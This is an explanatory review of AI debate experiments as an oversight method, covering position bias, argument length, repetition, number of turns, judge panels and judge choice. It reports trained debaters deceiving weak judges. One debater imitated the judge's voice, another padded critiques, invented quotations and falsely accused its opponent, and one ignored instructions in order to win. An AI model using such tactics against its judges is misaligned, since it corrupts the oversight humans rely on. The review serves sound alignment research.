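The second speaker in a sequential debate has an advantage partly because they read the first speaker's argument before replying and can aim at its weakest point. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because, in an earlier experiment, judges of sequential debates had favoured the second speaker. Moving second also helped in Irving and colleagues' pixel experiment, even though the judge couldn't see the order of the moves.

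In a simultaneous debate, neither side has this advantage within a round, so any effect of order must come from how the judge reads. In the detective debates, the debaters wrote their opening accusations independently, although these appear one after the other on the page. Their rebuttals answered a fixed statement of the other side's claim rather than what the other side actually wrote. The second speaker therefore had little chance to tailor a reply, which may be why speaking second gave no visible advantage.

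The format can't fully explain the judges' preferences, though. In the legal study the advocates also wrote without seeing each other's arguments, and the judges still leaned in different directions. Qwen3 8B with reasoning favoured the first party 58% of the time, while the larger Qwen3 32B with reasoning favoured the second 59% of the time. Even related models can therefore have opposite preferences. Irving and colleagues suggested a points handicap to offset the move order, but a handicap that suits one judge could make another's bias worse. Developers would have to measure it again whenever they changed the judge.

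### Longer arguments and more of them

Padding was one of four manipulations in the detective study. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal with many more words and one extra supporting reason. This moved verdicts towards the longer side by 11.1 percentage points, but with only 72 people judging these debates, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3. The other manipulations were jargon, logical fallacies and building later speeches around the opening facts. All four together moved verdicts by 8.6 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 14.2, so people were clearly open to some kind of manipulation.

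The figure for length is hard to interpret because a new supporting reason adds content as well as length. The researchers also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the side whose argument was rewritten and moved none away. The result therefore applies to long arguments selected for persuasiveness, and a typical long argument may have less effect.

Training can produce such arguments without anyone choosing them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw this in the Google DeepMind experiment, where Alice solved the mathematics problems and Bob criticised her solutions. Both were copies of one model, and a weaker model judged them. When the researchers put no limit on length, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured wordy text. Bob won whether or not Alice was right, so his wins were almost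 useless as evidence about her solutions. The game failed the addition test because allowing longer critiques changed who won.

The researchers solved this by limiting Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting points in proportion to any excess. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy held steady. However, a subtle mistake in a long calculation may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them in some way like this.

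The number of separate arguments seems to matter less, and its effect differs between judges. In the legal study, the side that made more arguments won significantly more often before five of the 20 judges, including all four Qwen set-ups, and significantly less often before three others. Its success rate ranged from 43% to 59%. Suttle and Lillis counted the arguments in existing submissions rather than adding any, so the longer lists may have differed in other ways. The counts, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 made, are also uncertain, because two people who had tried to count the arguments in 50 submissions agreed on the number in only one submission.

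The legal study also tested an addition that should help. It matched an advocate model against itself and gave one copy a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. That copy won more often in all eight comparisons, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times if the summary made no difference. But the advantage from these relevant legal points was usually modest, with a success rate below 60% in six of the eight.

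### One, two and three turns

Kenton and colleagues also varied the number of turns. In the shortest version, the judge saw only Alice's solution. In the next, Bob criticised it, and in the longest, Alice then replied to Bob. The researchers trained the debaters separately for each version, so the debaters could adapt to its rules. The experiment therefore tests the whole game rather than how a judge reads a fixed transcript.

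When only Alice had a turn, she learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included remarks that imitated the judge or Bob. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Its verdicts grew less reliable, and Alice's accuracy fell from its peak. When Bob also had a turn, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob's turn, and then stayed near that level.

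The benefit of a third turn depended on the judge. The standard judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, and in preliminary runs it gained nothing from hearing Alice's reply. The researchers then weakened it by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written answer to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's reliability and Alice's accuracy were both highest with three turns and lowest with one. With three turns, Alice became nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as she had with two turns under the standard judge.

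Adding a third turn also changes the last speaker from Bob to Alice, so the experiment can't show whether the weakened judge gained from hearing another argument or from hearing it from Alice. A four-turn version, with Bob speaking last again, would help separate these explanations.

The transcripts suggest that the reply itself was useful. In two-turn debates before the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge tended to believe him. When Alice could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. She didn't always reply well, and she learned to use capital letters, bold text and accusations against Bob. Guan and Hou's much smaller models had hardly learned to debate, so comparing different numbers of turns probably requires debaters that can improve with training.

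### Repetition

No published experiment appears to have made a debater repeat an argument and compared the verdict with that on the original debate. The closest evidence from people comes from Liu and colleagues, who used a strategy meant to exploit anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what one hears first. The debater returned to facts from its opening and organised its accusation and rebuttal around them. This moved verdicts towards that side by an estimated 9.2 percentage points, but the confidence interval (−2.4 to 20.4) includes zero. Even a clear effect could have come from better-organised speeches rather than from the repeated facts.

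One of the fallacies in the same study was begging the question, in which a speaker repeats the conclusion in new words as if it were a reason. But the researchers combined it with six other fallacies, and the estimated effect of all seven, 7.1 points, is also too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each reach a verdict on a debate, then discuss it as a panel. Judges outnumbered two to one changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges who started with a correct answer gave it up at least as readily as those who started with a wrong one.

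An outnumbered judge that sides with two copies of the same model may be counting one opinion twice, since the copies aren't independent. It may also have been given a new reason or simply gone along with the group.

The effect of repetition would be fairly easy to test directly. An experimenter could take finished debates and insert a second copy of one argument, either word for word or reworded. Comparing these with versions that have neutral filler of the same length instead would separate the effect of repetition from that of length. The experimenter could also place the copy either straight after the original or at the end, because a copy may matter only if it comes last, as with the last-word judge.

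### Showing the judge both orders

The usual remedy for order effects is to present each debate in both orders and average the verdicts. This removes position bias from a training reward, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling which side is right.

Llama shows how much the average can leave unsettled. With no assigned belief, it was right 83.3% of the time in one order and 42.4% in the other. Suppose it was right in both orders in a share $x$ of the debates. Its verdict then changed with the order in a share

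$$(0.833-x)+(0.424-x)=1.257-2x.$$

Since $x$ can be at most 0.424, Llama gave contradictory verdicts on at least 41% of the debates. If the designer settles these by coin toss, Llama's overall accuracy is 63%, below the 74% it achieved before reading any debate. If the designer discards them instead, the remaining verdicts are at least 72% accurate, but they cover at most 59% of the debates.

If a judge contradicts itself when the order is swapped, it could not settle the debate on its content, and a developer could send that debate to a stronger judge. But a verdict that stays the same in both orders can still be wrong. When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, order still hardly affected it, yet it was wrong more than 90% of the time.

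Averaging over both orders also doubles the number of judgments needed, and each order needs its own human judges because a person who has already read a debate can't judge it afresh. In a sequential debate, swapping the text would put replies before the arguments they answer, so the designer has to run a second debate with the roles exchanged, as Irving and colleagues suggested. This doesn't work when the roles are different in kind, as when Alice proposes a solution and Bob critiques it, because Bob can't criticise a solution that doesn't exist yet.

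### Simultaneous turns and panels

Having both sides write at once removes the second speaker's chance to tailor a reply. However, the judge still has to read one argument before the other, and the small models in Carro and colleagues' experiment showed large order effects in this format. Preventing replies can also lead to more mistakes. In Glazer and Rubinstein's debate over five facts, a listener made five mistakes when the debaters spoke at once and three when one could answer the other.

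A designer could combine simultaneous turns with a change of order between rounds. Carro and colleagues did this in their panel discussions by reversing the order of the judges' comments in the second round, so everyone had the same average position. With two speakers, the order becomes Alice, Bob, Bob, Alice. This works if an argument's influence rises or falls steadily with its position. But if a judge pays most attention to the beginning and the end, Alice benefits because she speaks both first and last.

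Larger panels may not help either. A majority vote reduces errors that differ from judge to judge, but it can magnify an error that the judges share. Suppose each judge is right 63% of the time when the correct side speaks first and 41% when it speaks second, as in the detective study. If three such judges read the debate in the same order and vote independently, the majority is right about 69% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. The gap grows from 22 percentage points to 32. The panel should therefore be large enough for half the judges to read each order.

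Voting did help when the debates' order was balanced. When Carro and colleagues grouped their human participants into threes after the experiment, the groups' majority verdicts rose from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Independent votes also avoid the pressure that led outnumbered models to change their answers.

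### Checklists, warnings and the choice of judge

Structured instructions could direct a judge's attention to the evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the answers to counterarguments separately before they decide. They point out that checklists have made court judges' decisions more consistent, but they did not test one on debates. Consistency alone would not be enough, since judges using the same checklist could all reach the wrong verdict.

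The participants' explanations suggest that a good checklist would depend on the case. In a story about a stolen necklace, 85% of those who relied on physical evidence, such as heel marks in the carpet, picked the culprit, compared with 25% of the rest. Many of the others suspected a colonel because his pockets were large enough to hide the necklace. In a story about a missing football player, those who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest (63% against 76%).

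Warnings about rhetorical tricks may have a similar weakness. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, against 63% for everyone else, but they were no better at finding the culprit. The researchers had manipulated the correct side as often as the wrong one, so a judge who distrusts the manipulated side rejects true claims as well as false ones.

Training can override the instructions given to debaters. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important mistakes, but he still learned to pick at trivial ambiguities because he was rewarded for winning. In a version without Bob, asking Alice to set out her solution in numbered steps led to lower peak accuracy and then a rapid decline. Showing the judge two solutions side by side also failed, because the model learned to exploit the judge even faster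 than with a single solution.

Another option is to use a more capable judge. Order had little measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models may be even less sensitive to it. But debate is meant for cases where the judge is weaker than the debaters, and Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that the weakest judges have the most to gain from extra turns.

Developers also can't just choose the judge that arguments influence least, because that judge may be unable to tell which of two competing arguments is better. This was true of GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning in the legal study, where a more skilled advocate had less of an advantage with it than with any other judge. When Suttle and Lillis showed it only an argument for the side it had originally rejected, it changed its verdict 82% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its higher reasoning setting.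 A developer can detect this problem by giving a judge the same debate twice, then in reverse order, and then with one side's arguments removed.
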